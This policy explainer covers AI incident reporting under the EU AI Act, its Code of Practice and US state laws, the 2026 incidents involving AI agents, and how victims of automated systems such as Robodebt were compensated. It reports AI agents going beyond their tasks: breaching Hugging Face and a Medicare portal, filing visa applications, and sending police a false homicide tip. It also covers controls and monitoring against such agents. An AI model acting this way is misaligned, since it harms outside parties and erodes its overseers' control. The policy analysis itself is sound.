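Flattering advice from a chatbot is a much harder case, because the company may not know who acted on it. The mesh process is a better model here, because it began with an open invitation instead of a list of victims. A company could likewise publish what went wrong and ask those affected to come forward. But mesh patients knew they were in pain, even when doctors didn't believe them, whereas someone who left a job on a chatbot's bad advice may still think the advice was good.

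## What do AI reporting laws require before a case can end?

AI reporting laws set tight deadlines for the first report of an incident, but most contain little about what must happen before the case ends. The main laws in the European Union and the United States do not appear to require a remedy for the people harmed before a case can close. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced models comes closest. It treats a serious incident as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to deal with the risk.

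### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Article 55 covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, if they are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), covers the OECD's four kinds of harm more narrowly. An AI system's malfunction or other incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or an infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a rights violation would be reportable only if it interfered significantly with people's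 rights on a large scale, and property damage only if the property could no longer serve its purpose. The draft also gives a single refused loan as an example of indirect harm. One wrongly rejected borrower therefore seems to count as harmed without the case being reportable, whereas a system that rejected everyone with a name from a certain region would be reportable. Air Canada's chatbot would fall outside Article 73 because answering questions about air fares is not a high-risk use.

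Suppose a bank uses scoring software that rejects applicants because of their names. The software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the rejected applicants are the affected persons.

### From the first report to corrective action

Once the bank identifies the problem, it must tell the software company immediately, which the Commission's draft interprets as within 24 hours. The company then reports to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale. As the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* shows, it must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. There is also an outer limit, which normally runs from the day the company or the bank became aware of the incident:

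- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which harms people's collective interests in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

The company may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later. Article 73 sets no date for the complete report.

After reporting, the company must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft treats software updates, configuration changes and overwritten training data as possible alterations. Engineers who roll a system back within the hour could therefore destroy evidence. But the company doesn't have to wait for permission once it has informed the authorities,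 so the rule need not delay containment by much.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. If the incident involves fundamental rights, it must also inform the public bodies that protect those rights. In the bank's case these could include an equality body, which might take an interest in the rejected applicants, although Article 73 doesn't require that body to help them.

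Article 73 does not define corrective action. The best guide is Article 20, which applies when a provider has reason to think its system breaches the Act. It lists four options: bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The first is a mechanism fix and the other three are forms of containment. Even a recall involves no refund, because the Act defines it as getting the system back or taking it out of use.

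Article 20 also requires the provider to inform the companies that distribute, import or use the system, but not the people the system harmed. The software company could correct its model, notify the bank and meet its duties under both articles, even if the bank never reconsidered the rejected applications.

### Which EU duties apply now?

Many of these duties are not yet in force. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation postponed most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 20. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment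 and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

It is less clear when Article 73 takes effect. It is in Chapter IX, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, says the provisions that define the legal framework for high-risk systems have been postponed. A provider could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, which would leave Article 73 with little practical force before December 2027.

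Developers of general-purpose models got no such delay, according to the National Law Review. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

| Provision | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
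|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Corrective action on high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 55 | Incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models | In force, and the Commission can enforce it |
| Article 73 | Incidents involving high-risk systems | Formally in force, but probably with little effect yet |
| Article 85 | Complaints to a market surveillance authority | In force |
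| Article 86 | Explanations of decisions based on high-risk systems | Formally in force, but probably with little effect yet |

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office will receive serious incident reports about these systems. A company that makes both the model and the product may therefore report to a single regulator under both reporting duties.

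The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a draft report form on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Its page still offered both as drafts in May 2026, and there is no clear sign that it has finalised them since.

### What the Commission's form leaves out

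The European Commission's form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is used for initial, follow-up and final reports. Much of it identifies the people involved and the product, including its serial number. The other fields cover the incident, its causes and the response, and a few of these relate only indirectly to a remedy.

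| Field | How close it comes to a remedy |
|---|---|
| Date of the incident, from one day "to" another | No definition of the second date |
| Description of what went wrong, its effects and the likely cause | Room to describe the harm |
| Estimated number of users affected | Leaves out people who were not users |
| Remedial actions taken after the incident | Could include a repayment or a corrected decision |
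| Corrective or preventive actions by the provider | Probably changes to the system |
| Root causes and conclusion, for the final report | Only the cause |
| Whether the provider has reviewed the risk assessment, and whether it is still adequate | Only future risk |

If the bank reconsidered the rejected applications, the best place for the software company to report it would be the field for remedial actions. But that field is under the heading "AI system information", so a provider would probably take it to mean repairs to the software. The provider could naturally enter "model retrained" and then mark the report as final. The form has no field for whether anyone has identified the people harmed or told them.

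The count of affected users could also mislead. In the example, only the bank uses the software, so the company might reasonably report one affected user even though the software had turned away 10,000 applicants.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the undefined end date could refer to the repair or to the remedy. If the software company corrected its model in March and the bank finished reviewing the old applications in October, a regulator reading the form would not know which event the company's end date referred to.

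Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that removes the ambiguity by defining the end date as the day the systems returned to normal functioning. Companies could apply this definition consistently, but it allows an incident to end once the system is repaired, even if the harm to people has not been remedied. The form does better at counting people, with separate fields for users and non-users.

### When an incident is "resolved" under the Code of Practice

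Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "and possible corrective measures to address them", without undue delay. It sets no timetable, but the Code of Practice does for developers that choose to follow it. Others can show compliance in other ways. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed these duties would apply to only about five to 15 companies.

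The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. The deadlines for the first report are close to those in Article 73, with an additional five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model. The first report must cover, as far as the developer knows:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and the victim or affected group
- the chain of events
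- which model was involved, and the evidence of its role
- what the developer has done or intends to do in response
- what it recommends that the authorities do

The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days after the incident "has been resolved" and must include a root cause analysis and any related patterns the developer has noticed, for example in near misses.

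Unlike the Commission's form for high-risk systems, the Code defines when an incident is resolved. The developer must have adopted "corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible", and measures to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A developer that only repaired its model would therefore not have resolved the incident if it could also have acted to rectify the harm.

This is a commitment to the people harmed, but a weak one. The developer has to adopt measures but not necessarily complete them, so announcing a compensation scheme might be enough even if nobody had been paid yet. The Code also does not define "rectify". If a chatbot contributed to someone's death, the developer could argue that the harm was impossible to rectify, even though it could still apologise to the family or compensate them.

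One of the Code's recitals also supports a narrow reading. Under it, signatories are to interpret all the commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A developer could cite this to argue that "rectify the harm" refers more to a continuing danger, such as stolen model files still in circulation, than to a family's losses.

The developer also makes the first judgement about whether the incident is resolved. It has some reason to close the incident early, because keeping it open requires at least 13 updates a year, but also some reason to wait, because closing it starts the 60-day period for a full root cause analysis. Neither incentive has much to do with whether the victims are better off.

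On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a separate form for these reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* says the form's fields follow the information that the Code requires. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal, a group of law firms, writes that it would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the form lacks one. If so, the AI Office would have to infer from the report's text whether the developer regarded the incident as resolved.

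Two other provisions could help people who seek a remedy later. Developers must keep their incident records for at least five years, so the evidence should still exist in most cases where people discover the harm late. They must also make it easier for users and other outsiders to report incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

### What can the people harmed do under the Act?

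The "Remedies" section of the Act gives affected persons two main rights, to complain and to receive an explanation. Neither right entitles them to compensation or a new decision.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they haven't been harmed themselves. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures. People can already use this right against AI systems that make intimate images of them without consent, which the Act has banned since 2 December 2026. A complaint might get such an app taken down, but it would not oblige the operator to find copies of the images or pay the person depicted.

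Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a significant decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems and they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected borrower could learn that the bank refused the loan because of the score, which would be useful evidence in a discrimination claim, but the bank would not have to reconsider the loan.

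Using these rights affects the incident file only indirectly, if at all. A complaint goes to the same kind of authority that receives Article 73 reports, so it might reveal an unreported incident or contradict the provider's report. A request for an explanation goes to the bank, and the software company might never hear of it. Neither article makes the provider keep its report open while a complaint or request is pending.

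### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. It requires them to report "critical safety incidents", a term for which Sidhu and colleagues quote four triggers:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
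- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth trigger can apply when nobody has been hurt.

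Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may amend the report but does not have to. SB 53 doesn't require a final report or define when an incident is resolved, so the initial report may be the only one California receives.

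New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version uses California's definition. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, shorter than California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline makes the report more useful as a warning but less likely to mention remedies, because three days is hardly enough to find out who was hurt.

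Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Annual audits might reveal that a developer never made a promised repair, which a single incident report cannot do. Auditors would presumably concentrate on the developer's safety measures rather than on what the people harmed received.

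These requirements apply to very few incidents. A refused loan, a false entry in a medical record or a misquoted air fare would not meet any of California's four triggers. The threshold can exclude serious security failures too. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that an incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet the threshold.

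### GovAI's proposals

In a September 2026 brief published by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, Zaheed Kara argues that the American state laws and the EU's rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that outsiders investigate them or that the industry learns from them. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but the EU's rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

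Kara makes seven recommendations. Policymakers should:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an AI agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it
5. specify what data developers must preserve
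6. test "safe harbor" arrangements, which would encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and ensure that the industry shares the lessons

The last recommendation would add a real condition for closing a case, because someone other than the developer would check that the repair had been made. California has no such condition, and under the EU's Code the developer itself reports what it has done. But the condition covers only the repair, and none of the seven recommendations, as GovAI summarises them, mentions a remedy for the people harmed.

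Some of them could still help victims. Preserved data and reliable tracing would make it easier for someone harmed by an AI agent to show whose agent it was. A safe harbor that only lowered regulatory penalties for early reporting would leave victims' claims intact, but one that kept the report out of court could deprive them of their best evidence.

### The case for a law that deals only with safety

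Reporting laws may omit remedies for good reasons. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes uses for incident reports that include preventing a recurrence, finding new risks, testing safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise treats reporting as a way to share information for managing risk. The Commission's draft guidance lists four aims for Article 73: early warning, accountability for providers, timely corrective measures and public trust. A report can serve all these purposes before anyone has worked out what the victims are owed.

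Speed matters most in the first days after an incident. If an AI system disables part of a power grid, other operators need to know within hours, and nobody could assess compensation that quickly.

Keeping remedies out of incident reports may also make the reports more candid. The Code's signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". If the same report had to set out what the company owed and to whom, the company's lawyers would have good reason to make it as vague as possible. American guidance on medical errors separates the investigation from disclosure to the patient, partly to protect the investigation.

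A market surveillance authority can test a product and order it off the market, but it has no particular expertise in valuing a lost job or an injury. Courts and insurers already value such losses under liability law.

Making closure depend on remedies could also delay the lessons from an incident. If "resolved" under the Code meant that every victim had received a remedy, the final report, with its full root cause analysis, would not be due until the last lawsuit had ended, perhaps years later. The four-weekly updates would include only some of the findings before then.

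These are strong arguments against keeping a safety regulator's file open until people are compensated, but much weaker arguments against collecting information about remedies. A final report could state how many of the people harmed the provider or deployer had identified, told and offered a remedy, and "none" could be an acceptable answer. This would not slow the first warning, and reports of near misses could leave the fields blank. Some companies would be less candid if they had to report an embarrassing zero. But on the Commission's present form, the software company's final report could look the same whether the bank had reconsidered every rejected application or none.

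## What was done for outsiders affected by AI agents in 2026?

When AI agents under test affected outside organisations in 2026, the companies running the tests mostly told those organisations what had happened and tightened their own controls. Accounts of three of the best-known cases describe notices, investigations and new safeguards, but no compensation.

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, and another sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. In all three cases, the agents went beyond their task. The State Department and the police had little to repair because neither acted on what it received. Hugging Face probably had more work to do, since a breached company usually has to check its systems, replace passwords and keys, and answer users' questions.

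### Hugging Face

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that OpenAI published a report on the breach and allowed an outside investigation. METR, which evaluates AI models, published the results of that investigation on 26 August 2026. OpenAI also reported the breach to the European Union's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and had opened its own investigation by mid-October.

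Hugging Face can learn from these inquiries what happened. Establishing and publishing the facts counts as satisfaction, one of the UN's forms of reparation. But Fischer and Presta mention no payment to Hugging Face and no help with its repairs. The two companies may have reached a private settlement, and Hugging Face is better placed to ask for one than most victims of an AI incident.

OpenAI may not have had to report the breach in the EU. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the kinds of harm the definition lists. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. The classification could matter to Hugging Face, because the Code of Practice's condition about rectifying the harm applies only to serious incidents.

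American law offers Hugging Face even less. According to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breaches, and no such breach has yet clearly met the thresholds in state laws. The main federal anti-hacking law requires proof that the attacker intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI system acted on its own. Hugging Face might still sue for negligence, but it would have to prove what the breach cost.

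### The visa applications and the police tip

Anthropic disclosed both of its cases on 9 October 2026.

| Step | Visa applications | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One application in May, 19 in August | 18 July |
| Detection | By early October, in a review of test transcripts | 28 September |
| Notice to the affected body | Early October | 7 October according to the police, 8 October according to Anthropic |
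| Announced fix | No live internet access during internal tests, for now | The same, after Anthropic shut down the test responsible and added a validation step for future ones |
| Repair or compensation | None reported | None reported |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the dates of the visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the State Department had processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Restoring the department to its earlier position may therefore have required little more than deleting 20 files.

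If Anthropic had noticed the single application in May, it might have prevented the 19 in August. When a test runs repeatedly, detecting a problem often helps contain it.

In Philadelphia, the model submitted its tip through a public website where people can share information about unsolved killings. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

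The police still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). They said their safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person who knew something about a homicide. They also pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

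According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the cases the company had identified had "minimal real-world impact". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out several kinds of action, but not submitting forms. The company thought the model had only been producing example content and had not been trying to mislead anyone, but said further analysis might change its view.

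Both sides have a point. The tip did little damage because the police website's spam filter caught it, but none of Anthropic's controls had stopped it. An investigator who received the tip might have spent days on it, and the victim's relatives might have heard there was a new witness.

Those relatives are also outsiders, though indirectly. Anthropic notified the police, who were much better placed to judge whether the family needed to hear about a message that nobody had acted on. Similarly, when an AI scribe put a false entry in a patient's record, the supplier needed another organisation to reach the patient.

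### Where the delay came from

According to the police's dates, 81 days passed between the tip and the notice. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to report it. Faster reporting could therefore have shortened the delay by at most nine days. To shorten it further, the company would have needed to notice sooner what its models had done.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff searched for earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. They first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which in August turned out to contain a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found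 the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic notified all the affected parties in those four incidents, but the organisation affected in January could not have heard about it from the company before August. An outsider who hasn't noticed anything wrong depends on the developer's search to find out, and the developer decides how widely to search and how severe a case must be to count.

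The nine days are easier to shorten. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic said it had shared its finding with the police as soon as its technical review was complete. The company may have made contact on 7 October and presented the finding at a meeting the next day, which would explain the conflicting dates. Nine days is not long for a review, but the police could have checked their records on the first day with only the date of the tip and the name of the website.

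In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for how it had handled the breach and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Hospitals in England are already expected to share findings this early under the duty of candour.

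### What the companies fixed

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is containment, and the condition for lifting it concerns only Anthropic's own security and monitoring, so the company could meet it regardless of what had happened to the outsiders.

It also announced longer-term changes. It is modifying how it trains its models, moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure and taking some public evaluations offline, and it has built tooling to block unwanted actions. According to Bot Mutiny, staff tested the tooling on the cases in Anthropic's report and it blocked them all. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the staff presumably had those cases in mind when they built it. Even if the tooling blocked 30 new,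 independent cases out of 30, its miss rate could still be about 10%, by the rule of three.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but thought it showed the need for credible third-party verification. The outsiders also have an interest in this, because although the Philadelphia police could confirm that the tip had gone to spam, they cannot check whether another is likely to arrive.

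Anthropic's report doesn't name the organisations directly affected. The company says they asked not to be named, and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. That seems reasonable, but it makes it harder for people who depend on those organisations to find out that something went wrong.

### The federal key practices

In mid-October, within about a week of Anthropic's disclosure, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents of this kind. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), contains ten practices for training and evaluating "super intelligence" (SI) agents, the US government's current term for highly capable AI agents.

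The agencies define an SI control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. Implicit limits matter in the Philadelphia case because the instructions had not mentioned forms, but Anthropic would almost certainly not have wanted its model to send false tips to the police. An event doesn't count as a control incident if an attacker tricked the agent into acting, because someone did instruct it.

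Under the American agencies' definition, a control incident "may or may not affect an external party", while the OECD's definition of an AI incident requires harm. The Philadelphia tip could therefore be an incident for the American agencies but only a hazard for the OECD. Many incidents under the American definition will have no victim, so a rule that made closure depend on a remedy would have to exempt them, as it would near misses.

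Three of the ten practices bear most directly on outsiders and on when work can resume:

- Practice 7, the only one in the recovery stage, is to "Verify and Strengthen Containment Before Resuming SI Agent Activity".
- Practice 8 is to "Coordinate with Affected Parties".
- Practice 9 is to "Notify Government".

NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents lets each organisation choose its own criteria for the end of recovery. Practice 7 fills this gap with at least one criterion for developers, which is that agents must be securely contained before they start work again. "Recovery" here means the developer's return to normal work, so a developer could meet this criterion while an outsider was still repairing a server.

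None of the ten titles mentions repairing or paying for an outsider's loss. Hoefer's longer list of what the guidance calls for doesn't include repairing such a loss either. The list covers preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs, analysing root causes, preparing after-action reports and strengthening controls before systems resume operation.

Practice 8 belongs to the reporting stage of the guidance, which suggests that the coordination it calls for is mainly about exchanging information. It could also include help with repairs, and a conscientious developer might well read it that way. A breached company needs to know which of its systems the agents reached, and the developer's logs may be the best record of that. Sharing them would let the company make repairs faster and at less cost.

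When the affected party was the State Department or the Philadelphia police, notifying the government was largely the same as coordinating with the affected party. Hugging Face is a private company, so a developer in OpenAI's position would have to notify the government and also coordinate with Hugging Face. A report to a federal agency would be a poor substitute for calling the company's security team.

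The agencies also note in the guidance that some practices may apply only to more serious incidents. They list severity scores among the areas for future work and, for now, ask each organisation to set its own scoring. The Philadelphia tip would rank low if a developer scored incidents by how far its agents had escaped control, but it could rank considerably higher if the developer scored them by what might have happened to outsiders.

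### The White House's demand

The US government's clearest call for a remedy came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump created on 4 October 2026. After Anthropic's disclosure, the task force told AI developers to report incidents with their models immediately and remedy any harm without delay, Hoefer reports. It also demanded that they cooperate with law enforcement and called the requirement "not optional", according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026).

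Despite that wording, the demand doesn't appear to have legal force of its own. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such incidents. The task force had no settled procedure for receiving reports when it made the demand. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing one. The key practices, published the next day, are voluntary.

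Companies still have reasons to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House in September that committed them to layers of controls and audits, and none of them would gain much from a public quarrel with the administration over a breach. This pressure probably works better for disclosure than for remedies. Officials can easily see whether a company has reported an incident once the incident is public. To judge whether the company has remedied "any harm", they would need to know who lost what, and someone would have to decide whether deleting a false record was enough or the company also owed money for the staff time.

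### Does the guidance neglect victims?

In an opinion article of 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the key practices leave victims "dangerously exposed".

The agencies say the document is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with limited human supervision, and that it may also apply to those that deploy such agents. A hospital or software company can consult NIST's general cybersecurity guidance on how to respond to an intrusion, much of which applies whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent.

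A document written for developers can fairly leave out advice on how victims can defend themselves, but it is the natural place to say that developers owe victims more. Only the developer can decide when its agents go back to work, and it holds most of the evidence about what they did. The agencies could have kept the same audience and added a sentence asking developers to offer help with repairs before restarting their agents.

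Under part of practice 2 in the guidance, developers should set up channels before any incident occurs so that affected third parties can report incidents and send information. Hugging Face could use such a channel if it traced strange activity on its servers to an AI company. A channel like this would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because the false tip was in their spam folder and they had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written it.

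## How far can people harmed by an automated system be restored?

Governments and companies can usually give back money that an automated system wrongly took. It is much harder to make up for what people lost because the money was gone, such as a house or years with their children, and some harm can't be undone at all. Even repayment can take years. Australia stopped its Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against people on benefits, in November 2019. The last payments to its victims are projected for July 2028.

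Robodebt automated simple arithmetic and involved no machine learning. The Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to choose which childcare benefit claims to examine, but officials and harsh rules caused most of the harm afterwards. Grok and the chatbots in the two American lawsuits are generative AI.

Incident databases list Robodebt anyway, partly because their scope is broad. AIAAIC stands for "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies", and the AI Incident Database also has an entry for Robodebt. Another reason to list it is that someone who receives a false debt notice can't see whether a neural network or simple division produced it, and needs much the same help either way.

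### Money wrongly taken: Robodebt

Australian law ties many benefits to what a person earns each fortnight. From about July 2015, the Department of Human Services instead took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a longer period and compared the result with what they had reported. Beach (2026) calls this income averaging in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement.

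Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost the job, and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose income stays the same all year, but people on benefits have often just lost or found work.

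The department then asked the person to explain the difference. If they didn't provide enough information, it decided they owed a debt, which it could collect by cutting later benefits or taking tax refunds or money from bank accounts. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected it as a basis for debts.

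| Date | Event | Time since the scheme stopped |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Scheme stops; class action begins | – |
| November 2020 | Government agrees to repay A$751 million and pay a further A$112 million | 1 year |
| June 2021 | Federal Court approves the first settlement | 1 year 7 months |
| 2022 | Claimants receive the A$112 million | Between 2 and 3 years |
| September 2025 | Government agrees to pay another A$475 million | 5 years 10 months |
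| June 2026 | Federal Court approves the second settlement | 6 years 7 months |
| February or March 2027 | Last fixed payments expected | 7 years 3 or 4 months |
| July 2028 | Last individually assessed payments projected | 8 years 8 months |

The time between stopping the system and the last projected payment is about twice as long as the scheme ran. The refunds came much sooner. The government announced them in May 2020, and the agreement to repay the full A$751 million, with A$112 million in interest, followed that November, according to The Conversation.

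By 2021 the Robodebt scheme had stopped, the government had agreed to return the money, and a court had approved a settlement. Under almost any rule for closing an incident, it would have looked closed. But the settlement gave a share only to people from whom the government had collected money, so people who had lived for years with a false debt and paid nothing towards it got no money.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new allegation, that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In September 2024 two members of the class action sought permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement, and a year later the government settled that case too. The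 Attorney-General, Rowland, said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The new compensation is more than four times the old, so the court-approved 2021 settlement was a poor guide to what the claims were worth.

Claimants can now choose between a quick payment and a more carefully assessed one. People who had money taken for debts based wholly on averaging, or who paid more than they turned out to owe, can receive A$1,750 without providing evidence. People who paid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had collected, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the unlawful debt caused them some loss.

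An individual assessment takes longer but can lead to a much larger payment. It covers further financial losses, up to A$20,000 for certain non-financial harm, up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness, and uncapped aggravated damages for particularly offensive conduct. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated on 21 October 2026, the fixed payments are scheduled for October 2026 to March 2027, and individual payments are expected to start in mid-2028. Justice Beach wrote that the suffering was continuing and that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

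### Money and lasting damage: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and must repay any amount they turn out not to be entitled to. For years the tax administration reclaimed whole years of benefit over small mistakes, and it wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International criticised the model in 2021 for treating foreign nationality as a risk factor. It also found that the officials weren't told why an application had scored so high. The scores influenced which families came under suspicion, but officials and rules determined what happened next, so a fairer model would have put different families through the same process. Today's recovery operation checks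 for failures in that process, such as benefits stopped without an individual assessment, excessive demands for documents and rejections over the slightest irregularity.

The recovery operation has nearly finished its first stage. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied, the Dutch finance ministry had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, and 43,301 had received at least €30,000, according to the ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

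That €30,000 is a minimum, which parents receive even if their calculated compensation comes to less. Compensation for material damage is 25% of the amount by which the parent lost out. For distress, parents receive €500 for every half-year from the first bad news to the date of the decision, so a parent who got the first bad news in early 2012 and a decision in early 2024 would receive €12,000. About 61% of the victims assessed were awarded €30,000 or less, 1,864 were awarded more than €90,000, and the average award was about €40,400.

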